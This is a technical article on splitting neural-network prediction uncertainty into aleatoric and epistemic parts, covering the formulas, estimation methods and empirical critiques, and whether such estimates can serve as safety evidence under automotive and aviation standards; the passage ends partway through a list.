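# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in safety standards for machine learning in cars and aircraft

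## What do "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean, and what does a safety standard ask for?

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in a model's predictions into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and suitable further data or a better model could reduce it. Researchers have developed many methods for estimating both in neural networks, often citing safety-critical uses such as medicine and driving as the reason.

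People who assess the safety of cars and aircraft use a separate vocabulary, which includes failures per hour, levels of rigour in development, and structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Both vocabularies now apply to learned components, because manufacturers want to put them into vehicles. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

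### Dice, coins and the choice of model

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). In *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) trace the terms to two historical ideas of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Engineers later applied the words to uncertainty in their models, and machine-learning researchers adopted them from engineering.

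Much of the later literature relies on a definition from *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), a paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen on risk and reliability analysis in engineering ("aleatory" is a variant of "aleatoric"). They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The classification therefore depends on the modeller and the model as well as on the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen write that the two words have an unambiguous meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that what is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote both remarks and agree with them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019).

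Suppose a model of a fair die contains only the six faces. Each face has a probability of one sixth, further rolls will not improve the forecast, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues observe that if someone measures the die's starting position and every rotation, the roll becomes a deterministic physical process with no aleatoric uncertainty. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance that remains in the outcome for given inputs and treat everything else as epistemic, so changing the inputs moves the boundary between the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

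Flipping a coin of unknown bias involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of someone who has just been handed a coin. After a handful of flips, they cannot tell whether it is fair or slightly biased. After a thousand, they would know the bias far better but still could not predict the next flip. For a roughly fair coin, the standard error of the estimated share of heads is about 16 percentage points after ten flips and about 1.6 after a thousand. More flips keep reducing the epistemic uncertainty about the coin's bias, but they do not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness of the next flip.

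Engineers commonly face both kinds of uncertainty at once. When a structural engineer estimates wind loads on a building, the wind is random, and the engineer knows its statistics only from a finite historical record. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* describes this as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when a system can refuse to decide or can collect the information it lacks. For a single forced guess, it may not matter. They compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads on the next flip is one half for both.

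The distinction also matters over repeated trials, and this reason is more important for safety. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin but 1 in 11 for the coin of unknown bias, because the same unknown bias affects every flip. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who treats it as plain randomness will miss the dependence.

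### The logic of a safety standard

A safety standard sets out how to get from a list of possible harms to a defensible claim that a product is safe enough. The main one for automotive electronics is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which engineers call ISO 26262. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its counterpart for aircraft software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

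Engineers first list the hazards, meaning the ways the system's behaviour could hurt someone, such as a car braking for no reason or failing to brake when it should. They then rate each hazard. ISO 26262 uses ratings for the severity of the injury, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how well the driver or others could still avert the harm). DO-178C uses severity alone. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, and favoured using severity alone for software and other cases where nobody has a statistically valid probability of failure.

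The rating determines how much the engineers must do. It may set a numerical target, which is a maximum failure rate per hour of operation. It also sets an assurance level, which is how rigorous the development must be. Cars use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Aircraft use the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from E, the least strict, to A. A stricter level requires more analysis, testing and independent review. Finally, the developer must provide evidence that the work was done and that its results support the safety claim.

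The target and the assurance level exist side by side because engineers recognise two sorts of failure.

- A **random hardware failure** occurs unpredictably through physical causes, as when a solder joint cracks or a memory chip wears out. No one can say when a particular chip will fail, but the failures of many chips follow a probability distribution, so engineers can give a rate per hour.
- A **systematic failure** has a fixed cause in the design or the process, such as a programming error or a missing requirement. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents will remove it, as the vendor guide *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* explains.

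*Random Failure*, an IADC Lexicon entry that reproduces an ISO technical report on reliability, uses probability to distinguish systematic failures from random ones. A systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold. For example, a faulty line of code fails every time the program reaches it with the wrong values. ISO 26262 therefore assigns no probability of occurrence to systematic failures and counters them through rigorous development.

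The word "systematic" can mislead because its meaning varies by field. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give it as a synonym for "epistemic", and "statistical" as a synonym for "aleatoric". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns physicists against equating these terms, because "statistical" and "systematic" classify an uncertainty by its source, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" classify it by its nature. In ISO 26262, "systematic" describes a failure, which is an event in a machine, whereas an uncertainty is a state of knowledge or a spread of outcomes, so the shared word is not evidence that the standard's terms correspond to "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

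A safety claim must also state the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. For a car, these might be dry motorways in daylight; for a landing aid, certain runways, approach angles and visibilities. Developers of self-driving cars usually build an ODD from traffic scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), a proposal whose contributors include engineers from NASA Ames and Airbus, starts instead from the parameters of the data the component will receive. Aviation also separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, provides a tabular language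 for describing both, because developers had no further guidance on how to define them.

A safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, uses a structured set of claims and evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe. The main claim is broad, for instance that the car will not injure pedestrians through a fault in its braking system. Narrower claims about the hardware, the software and the conditions of use support it, and each of these is backed by a test report, an analysis or a field record. Burton (2022) notes in *Safety assurance under uncertainty* that such an argument is only as strong as the confidence people can have in the information it is based on.

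ISO 26262 aims for the absence of "unreasonable risk", and Van Eikema Hommes noted that such standards would benefit from a precise definition of that phrase. How much risk is reasonable is a social judgement that cannot be derived from a failure rate or an uncertainty estimate.

### Standards, regulations, means of compliance and certificates

Discussions of AI safety often use these four terms loosely, and the differences decide who can oblige whom to do what.

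A standard is a document that an expert body has agreed on. ISO publishes one after at least 75% of the national member bodies that vote approve it. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. Van Eikema Hommes classes ISO 26262 as a voluntary industry standard. A regulation, however, has the force of law. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are government regulations, despite their name, and set the minimum performance that vehicles must achieve.

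A means of compliance is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a product satisfies a regulation. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as one, but a manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade them to accept it. A certificate is an authority's formal finding that a particular product meets the regulations that apply to it. Aircraft designs need one before they enter service. For cars, European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against the federal rules.

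The most detailed European material on learned components in aircraft is a pair of concept papers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which are not among the four. The first, announced as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, was meant to give applicants an early view of what EASA might come to expect. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) extended the guidance to Level 2, where a system takes decisions automatically under human oversight. Either paper gives developers a good idea of the agency's thinking, but following it does not count as complying with a rule.

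### Two detectors

We compare the vocabularies using two examples of learned components that turn camera images into output a vehicle acts on.

The first is a pedestrian detector in a car. For each frame, the network outputs boxes around people, with a confidence score for each box, and the car uses this output to decide when to brake. Aleatoric uncertainty arises, for example, at dusk, when sensor noise and motion blur reduce a distant figure to a few grey pixels that could equally be a person or a post. Another thousand dusk images from the same camera would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as having hardly any images of wheelchair users. The hazardous error is a missed pedestrian, where the detector reports an empty road and the car does not brake.

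Burton's case study of such an error is the collision of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian whom its automated driving system had failed to detect correctly. In his analysis, the technical failure was one layer among several. The safety driver was not watching the system properly, the company's oversight of the driver was inadequate, and regulators had not settled who was accountable for the safety of automated driving. The technical failure could have happened without anything breaking. Safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard in an intact system, and a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers these shortcomings.

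The second example is a runway detector that guides a landing. The network locates the edges of the runway in the image from a forward camera, and the aircraft computes its own position from them. Haze and pixel noise are a source of aleatoric uncertainty because they blur the edges, so even a perfect network could place them only to within a few pixels. A training set with no snow-covered runways would be a source of epistemic uncertainty. The hazardous error is a runway position that is wrong by several metres, given without a warning when the aircraft is close to the ground and the crew has little time to notice.

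The dusk example shows why this dependence on the model matters to engineers. A thermal camera would separate the grey smudge into a warm person and a cold post. The uncertainty that looked irreducible was a result of the choice of sensor. The developer would then need thermal training images, which would bring new epistemic uncertainty. When a manufacturer labels an uncertainty aleatoric in its safety documents, it is also recording a design decision that an assessor may want to question.

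Uncertainty research produces numbers about single predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend this focus with the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, rather than on average. A safety assessor, by contrast, needs a claim about the whole system, across its entire ODD and over the years that a fleet of such cars will be on the road. At 30 frames a second, the pedestrian detector analyses 108,000 images in an hour of driving. Adding up the numbers for single frames will not produce the assessor's claim if the errors are correlated, as the flips of the unknown coin are. A network that has never learned to recognise a wheelchair user is likely to miss the same person in the next frame too, and so is every copy of it in other cars. The use of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates in certification depends on whether they can nevertheless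 support the kind of claim a safety standard requires.

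## How is a model's uncertainty divided into two numbers?

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its output, until the outputs fit the training data. Many different settings of the parameters usually fit about equally well, and the standard way to divide a model's uncertainty is to compare their predictions. The uncertainty counts as aleatoric when all the plausible settings give the same uncertain prediction for an image. It counts as epistemic when each setting gives a firm prediction but the predictions differ, because more data would rule out some of the settings.

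Let x be the input, such as a camera image, y the quantity to predict, and θ (theta) one setting of all the network's parameters. A network with setting θ gives a probability distribution for y, written p(y | x, θ), where the bar means "given". The posterior distribution, p(θ | D), describes how plausible each setting is given the training data D. It is calculated by combining the prior, which is the plausibility of each setting before any data, with a measure of how well each setting fits the data. Averaging p(y | x, θ) over the posterior gives the model's overall prediction, p(y | x).

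*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to split the uncertainty in a network's overall prediction. One measures uncertainty by variance and suits regression, where the network predicts a number. The other uses entropy and suits classification, where the network chooses among categories.

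### Variance, for a measured quantity

Suppose the runway detector predicts the horizontal position of a runway edge, in pixels. For a given θ, its prediction has a mean μ(θ) and a variance σ²(θ). The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so for that θ the mean of y² is σ²(θ) + μ(θ)². Write E for an average over the posterior. Averaging the mean of y² over all settings, then subtracting the square of the overall mean, gives

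Var(y | x) = E[σ²(θ)] + E[μ(θ)²] − (E[μ(θ)])²

The last two terms together are the variance of μ(θ), so

Var(y | x) = E[σ²(θ)] + Var[μ(θ)]

The law of total variance splits the variance of a model's prediction into two terms. E[σ²(θ)] is the aleatoric part, the noise variance the model predicts, averaged over plausible settings of its parameters θ. Var[μ(θ)] is the epistemic part, which measures how much the mean prediction μ(θ) varies across those settings.

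Suppose five networks each predict a noise variance of 9 square pixels, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. On a clear image of a familiar runway, their means are 411, 412, 413, 414 and 415. The variance of these means, 2, is the epistemic part, so the total variance is 11 and the standard deviation is 3.3 pixels. On an image of a snow-covered runway, the means are 390, 401, 413, 425 and 436. Their average is still 413 and the aleatoric part is still 9, but the epistemic part rises to 269 and the standard deviation to about 17 pixels.

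Variance does not capture the full shape of a distribution. One network might predict a single broad peak around pixel 413 while another predicts two narrow peaks on either side of it, with the same mean and variance. The epistemic part is then zero, even though the predictions differ considerably. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the entropy-based split for data with several peaks.

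### Entropy, for a category

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where Σ sums over the categories, and its unit is the bit. For a choice between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", entropy is 1 bit when both have probability 0.5, about 0.14 bits when the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, and zero when one category is certain.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(y | x). The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies that the individual settings give, E[H(y | x, θ)]. The epistemic part is the difference, which turns out to be a standard quantity called the mutual information between y and θ:

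H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Mutual information compares each setting's probabilities with the averaged ones:

I(y; θ | x) = E[ Σ p(y | x, θ) log₂ ( p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x) ) ]

Mutual information is the average of log[p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x)], which equals the average of log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x). The average of log p(y | x, θ) is −E[H(y | x, θ)], and the average of −log p(y | x) is H(y | x). Mutual information is therefore H(y | x) − E[H(y | x, θ)], so the total uncertainty H(y | x) is the sum of E[H(y | x, θ)] and the mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if all plausible settings of θ give identical probabilities.

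The formula came into use as a way to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed picking those for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual settings of θ give confident predictions, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same number also measures how much the label is expected to reveal about θ. It was designed to find useful training examples, which is a different task from signalling that a car's detector may be wrong.

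### Three inputs to a pedestrian detector

Suppose ten networks each estimate the probability that a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. Input A shows the ambiguous figure at dusk. Input B shows a person crouching beside a parked car, a posture that was rare in the training images. Input C shows a pedestrian in a bulky carnival costume unlike anything in the training images.

| Input | Outputs of the ten networks | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
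|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | five 0.02, five 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| C | all 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, but splitting the uncertainty distinguishes them. For A, every network predicts 0.5, so the whole bit is aleatoric. For B, each network is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.14 bits, and the remaining 0.86 bits are epistemic because they come from disagreement between the networks. A developer might therefore collect more images of crouching people for B and consider a better sensor for A.

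For input C, all ten networks miss the pedestrian with the same confidence, so the total uncertainty is low and the epistemic part is zero. This is the dangerous case, because an empty road for which all ten networks correctly output 0.02 would produce the same row in the table.

Researchers sometimes use variance for categories too. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p across the settings. Input A has an aleatoric part of 0.25 and an epistemic part of 0, input B has about 0.02 and 0.23, and input C has about 0.02 and 0. The ranking is the same as in bits, but the epistemic share of B is 92% instead of 86%. An engineer therefore cannot reuse an alarm threshold set on one measure for the other.

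### Estimating the two parts

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists five families of methods: Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, approximations to ensembles that take less computation, and methods that need only one pass or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

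The aleatoric part is the cheaper one to estimate. In classification, the entropy of a single network's output already provides a number. In regression, the network needs an additional output for the noise variance. David Nix and Andreas Weigend described such a network in 1994, and Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made the idea popular for images. Training minimises

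(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value, μ the predicted value, σ² the predicted variance and log the natural logarithm. Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term. For an error of 6 pixels, the sum is 18 if σ² is 1, about 2.3 if σ² is 36 and about 3.0 if σ² is 400. The best value is the squared error itself, so over many similar images the output settles near the average squared error that remains. No one has to label the images with their noise level. The method does assume a shape for the noise. Kendall and Gal derived the formula for Gaussian noise, but in their experiments they assumed a Laplace distribution, which penalises large errors less heavily, because it usually performed better. The additional output costs almost nothing at run time. It provides no epistemic estimate, since there is only one setting of θ and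 so nothing to compare it with.

Bayesian neural networks approximate the posterior explicitly. The developer chooses a prior, often a Gaussian centred on zero for every parameter, and fits a manageable distribution to the posterior. At run time the software draws several settings from this distribution and passes the image through the network once for each. A common version learns a mean and a variance for every parameter, which doubles the number of values to store. The results depend on the prior and on the quality of the approximation. Depeweg and colleagues tried several approximations on the same problems. Only one gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treated as the gold standard. The widely used variational Bayes was among those that gave a different split.

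Monte Carlo dropout requires fewer changes. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to keep it from fitting the training data too closely. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as fitting an approximate posterior over θ. The developer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network T times. Different units are off each time, so the passes act as T draws of θ from that posterior. If the network also has a noise output, Kendall and Gal estimate the aleatoric part as the average of the T predicted variances and the epistemic part as the variance of the T predicted values, as in the law of total variance.

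The method assumes that randomly deleting units imitates the real uncertainty about the parameters. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the approximation coarse and notes that the estimates are sensitive to the dropout rate, the share of units deleted. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) raise a more basic doubt, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and developers often choose the dropout rate without reference to it.

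The other difficulty is run time. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels on a graphics card of the time. Fifty dropout passes often made such a network 50 times slower, which would mean 7.5 seconds an image. A detector that handles 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each. The passes could run in parallel, but Kendall and Gal found this difficult because of the card's limited memory. Networks that use dropout only in their last few layers avoid most of the delay, because the software repeats only those layers. Hardware has improved since 2017, yet *GroupEnsemble* (2026) still describes the delay as often prohibitive for autonomous driving. Object detectors need a further step, because each pass produces its own set of boxes and the software must work out which boxes refer to the same object before it can compare them.

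A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately. Each network starts from different random parameters and goes through the whole training set in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default. They found that performance got worse when they gave each network its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model, because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Running five networks takes about five times the computation and memory of running one. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still calls deep ensembles a gold standard, but notes that these demands limit their use in large vision tasks.

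*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information makes sense only if θ is a random quantity, which is a Bayesian assumption. An ensemble has no explicit prior, but the formula can still be applied by treating the five networks as equally likely values of θ. This assumes that five random starts produce a fair sample of all the networks that the data would allow, and five is a small sample.

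Evidential networks need only one pass. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the usual class probabilities with a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, which is used in place of the spread across different networks. With K classes, let S be the total evidence plus K. The probability of a class is its evidence plus one, divided by S, and the epistemic uncertainty is u = K / S. This lets the network distinguish a lack of evidence from strong but evenly balanced evidence. For example, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" each have a probability of 0.5 whether there is no evidence or 49 units for each class, but u is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

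Sensoy and colleagues added a training penalty for evidence that favours the wrong class, so that total evidence shrinks towards zero on images the network cannot classify. The penalty applies only to training images, so the method relies on the assumption that evidence will also fall on unfamiliar inputs. Evidential networks need little computation, which makes them attractive for robots, and *ELLIPSE* (2026) uses one for this reason to predict a robot's path.

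### Dependence on the model, the prior and the data

Each of these methods measures how a particular collection of models varies, so a different collection would give different numbers for the same image. Suppose the developer replaces one of the ten networks with a different design that outputs 0.98 for input C. The total uncertainty rises from 0.14 to 0.52 bits and the epistemic part from zero to 0.38 bits, even though the image and the other nine networks are unchanged.

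The coin of unknown bias shows how the epistemic part depends on the prior. Before any flips, one person considers every bias equally plausible. Another is as confident that the coin is roughly fair as if she had seen 49 heads and 49 tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. The epistemic part is 0.28 bits for the first person and less than 0.01 for the second. The first person knows nothing about the coin, yet 0.28 bits is well below the 0.86 bits of input B. Critics of mutual information object that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

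Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs, first on a quarter of the training set and then on all of it. On the same test photographs, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.49. The fall in epistemic variance matched the theory in this case, though other experiments have tested whether the two numbers reliably behave as predicted.

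*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that the entropy formula is meant to estimate how much uncertainty would remain after the model had learned from unlimited further data (the irreducible part) and how much that data would remove (the reducible part). A developer has only a finite data set, so the formula uses the current model to predict what further data would look like. If the current model is wrong about the world, the estimate of the reducible part can be badly wrong too.

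This happens with input C. All ten networks trained on the same images, none of which trained them to respond to a costumed figure. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, warn that networks in an ensemble are not guaranteed to differ more where training data are sparse. They propose a separate "domain" term that measures how unusual the input is without using the network's prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether a model deserves trust, and that developers must check its predictions against an outside reference. For input C, that check would require a labelled image of someone in such a costume.

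## Do the two numbers measure what their names say?

If a manufacturer offered an epistemic uncertainty estimate as safety evidence, an assessor would want to know whether the number is right. Engineers usually check an estimate against the true value, but nobody has a true value for epistemic uncertainty.

### Labels show errors but not their sources

On the snow-covered runway, the five networks gave a total variance of 278 square pixels, with an aleatoric part of 9 and an epistemic part of 269. Suppose the label shows that the prediction was 12 pixels off. That error would fit equally well if the two values were swapped. With several hundred images of similar total variance, an assessor could check whether the average squared error is close to 278, but this would test only the total, not how it is split between the two parts.

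Repeated labelling gives a partial substitute for the true aleatoric uncertainty. Several people label the same image, and the spread of their answers indicates how ambiguous it is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used such labels for two collections of photographs: ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, with 60,000 tiny images in ten. On ImageNet, nearly all the methods tested had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Ties in the annotators' data make a perfect score impossible, and the highest achievable score is unknown.

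Annotators cannot supply a true epistemic value for an image, because epistemic uncertainty also depends on the network and its training data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a reference based on collecting the training set afresh many times, training a network on each version, and measuring how much the predictions for one image vary. They point out that this comparison is possible only in simulation, where a known rule generates the data. For a pedestrian detector, it would mean repeating the data collection dozens of times. They do not regard the reference as a ground truth, since it changes with the network design and the training method.

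Researchers therefore test the estimates indirectly. They ask what properties any measure of ignorance should have, or they alter the data in a known way and see how the two numbers change.

### Requirements for a measure of ignorance

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of each kind of uncertainty should have and shows that the entropy formulas lack several of them.

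One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the model knows nothing. For the coin of unknown bias, the formulas count only 0.28 of the 1 bit as epistemic, so someone who has never seen the coin flipped would attribute nearly three quarters of the uncertainty to irreducible chance. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit for someone who knows a good deal about the coin, namely that it has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

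They also require that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities moves without changing width. If every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally plausible, the epistemic part is 0.04 bits, but for the equally wide range from 0.6 to 1 it is 0.07 bits. The variance-based measure meets this requirement because both ranges have the same variance. It still fails the requirement about ignorance, since the variance is 0.083 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.25 for the coin with two heads or two tails.

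The two parts must add up to the total, which cannot exceed 1 bit when there are two categories, so an image with an aleatoric part of 1 bit must have an epistemic part of zero. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume, seen as a few grey pixels at dusk, should score high on both, but the formula does not allow it. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that, for an ideal measure, subtracting the epistemic part from the total would give at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

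These requirements are open to dispute. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the entropy formulas are mathematically correct and acknowledge that someone might want uncertainty to depend on where the plausible range lies. An assessor could accept mutual information as a measure of disagreement between networks, but would need more evidence before accepting it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Evidential networks, which estimate an amount of evidence for each class, have a more basic problem. Jürgens and colleagues analysed the losses used to train them, including the one that Sensoy and colleagues used. They proved that, without a penalty term, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise such a loss by giving an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even if it has seen very little data. A common type of penalty prevents this, but it does so by fixing the total epistemic uncertainty across the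 training images at a level the developer chooses. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), a concurrent critique of the same methods, reviews these proofs.

Jürgens and colleagues then ran a simulation in which the true probability of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They built their reference by drawing the training set 100 times, using sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. For the type of loss that Sensoy and colleagues used, training without a penalty gave almost no epistemic uncertainty. With a penalty, the uncertainty was larger but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing the strength of the penalty by orders of magnitude did not make the uncertainty match the reference. They conclude that the values have no quantitative meaning. If an evidential detector gives an epistemic uncertainty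 of 0.02 for one image and 0.04 for another, an assessor cannot infer that the actual epistemic uncertainty is twice as large for the second.

### Experiments that change the data

In theory, more training data should reduce the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged. Kendall and Gal's distance estimates behaved this way, but the uncertainty estimates in later classification experiments did not. Wimmer and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian posterior around a single trained network. The aleatoric estimate fell as the data grew in three of the four combinations of dataset and method.

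De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with four methods, and the aleatoric estimate usually rose. The two experiments may have had opposite results because de Jong and colleagues gave the networks more passes through the smaller training sets. In both, the supposedly irreducible number changed with the amount of data, so a manufacturer could not use a high aleatoric estimate alone to argue that collecting more data would be pointless.

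Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the two estimates differ, using the entropy formulas to compute both for 12 methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. An image with a high value for one almost always had a high value for the other, and they concluded that none of the methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

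De Jong and colleagues reject correlation as a test. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same images, so accurate estimates of the two must correlate. This is likely on roads, where images taken at dusk or in heavy rain are both noisier and less common. Mucsányi and colleagues had already considered this overlap and estimated that it could account for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. However, their figure relies on another estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so it is not conclusive.

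De Jong and colleagues instead propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They shrink the training set to raise epistemic uncertainty, and randomly swap labels, without changing the images, to raise aleatoric uncertainty. The loss of accuracy in each experiment indicates how much uncertainty they added. Each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty and not with the other. Both conditions need checking, because a method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would meet the first.

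*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also treats this independence, which de Jong and colleagues call orthogonality, as the correct criterion. The table gives the absolute correlations for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

| Estimate | Correlation with errors from too little data | Correlation with errors from swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 (ideal: 1) | 0.02 (ideal: 0) |
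| Aleatoric | 0.95 (ideal: 0) | 1.00 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic estimate passes both tests. The aleatoric estimate tracks label noise almost perfectly but responds nearly as strongly to a shortage of data. This result is more favourable than what Mucsányi and colleagues concluded, because it suggests that one of the two numbers can measure the kind of uncertainty it is named for.

This result may not carry over to the networks that manufacturers use. De Jong and colleagues also took three copies of a network trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, a common way to save data and computation. The epistemic estimates became very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. A plausible reason is that all three copies started from the same parameters, so their predictions differed little. The method also measures averages over whole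 data sets, and de Jong and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee a correct split for any single image. They write that such estimates "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" in high-stakes uses.

### More than two quantities under two names

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers use the same word for different things. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* identifies four quantities that researchers have called aleatoric:

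- the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited further data
- the randomness in the process that produced the training data
- the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model
- the average entropy of the predictions that the plausible parameter settings give

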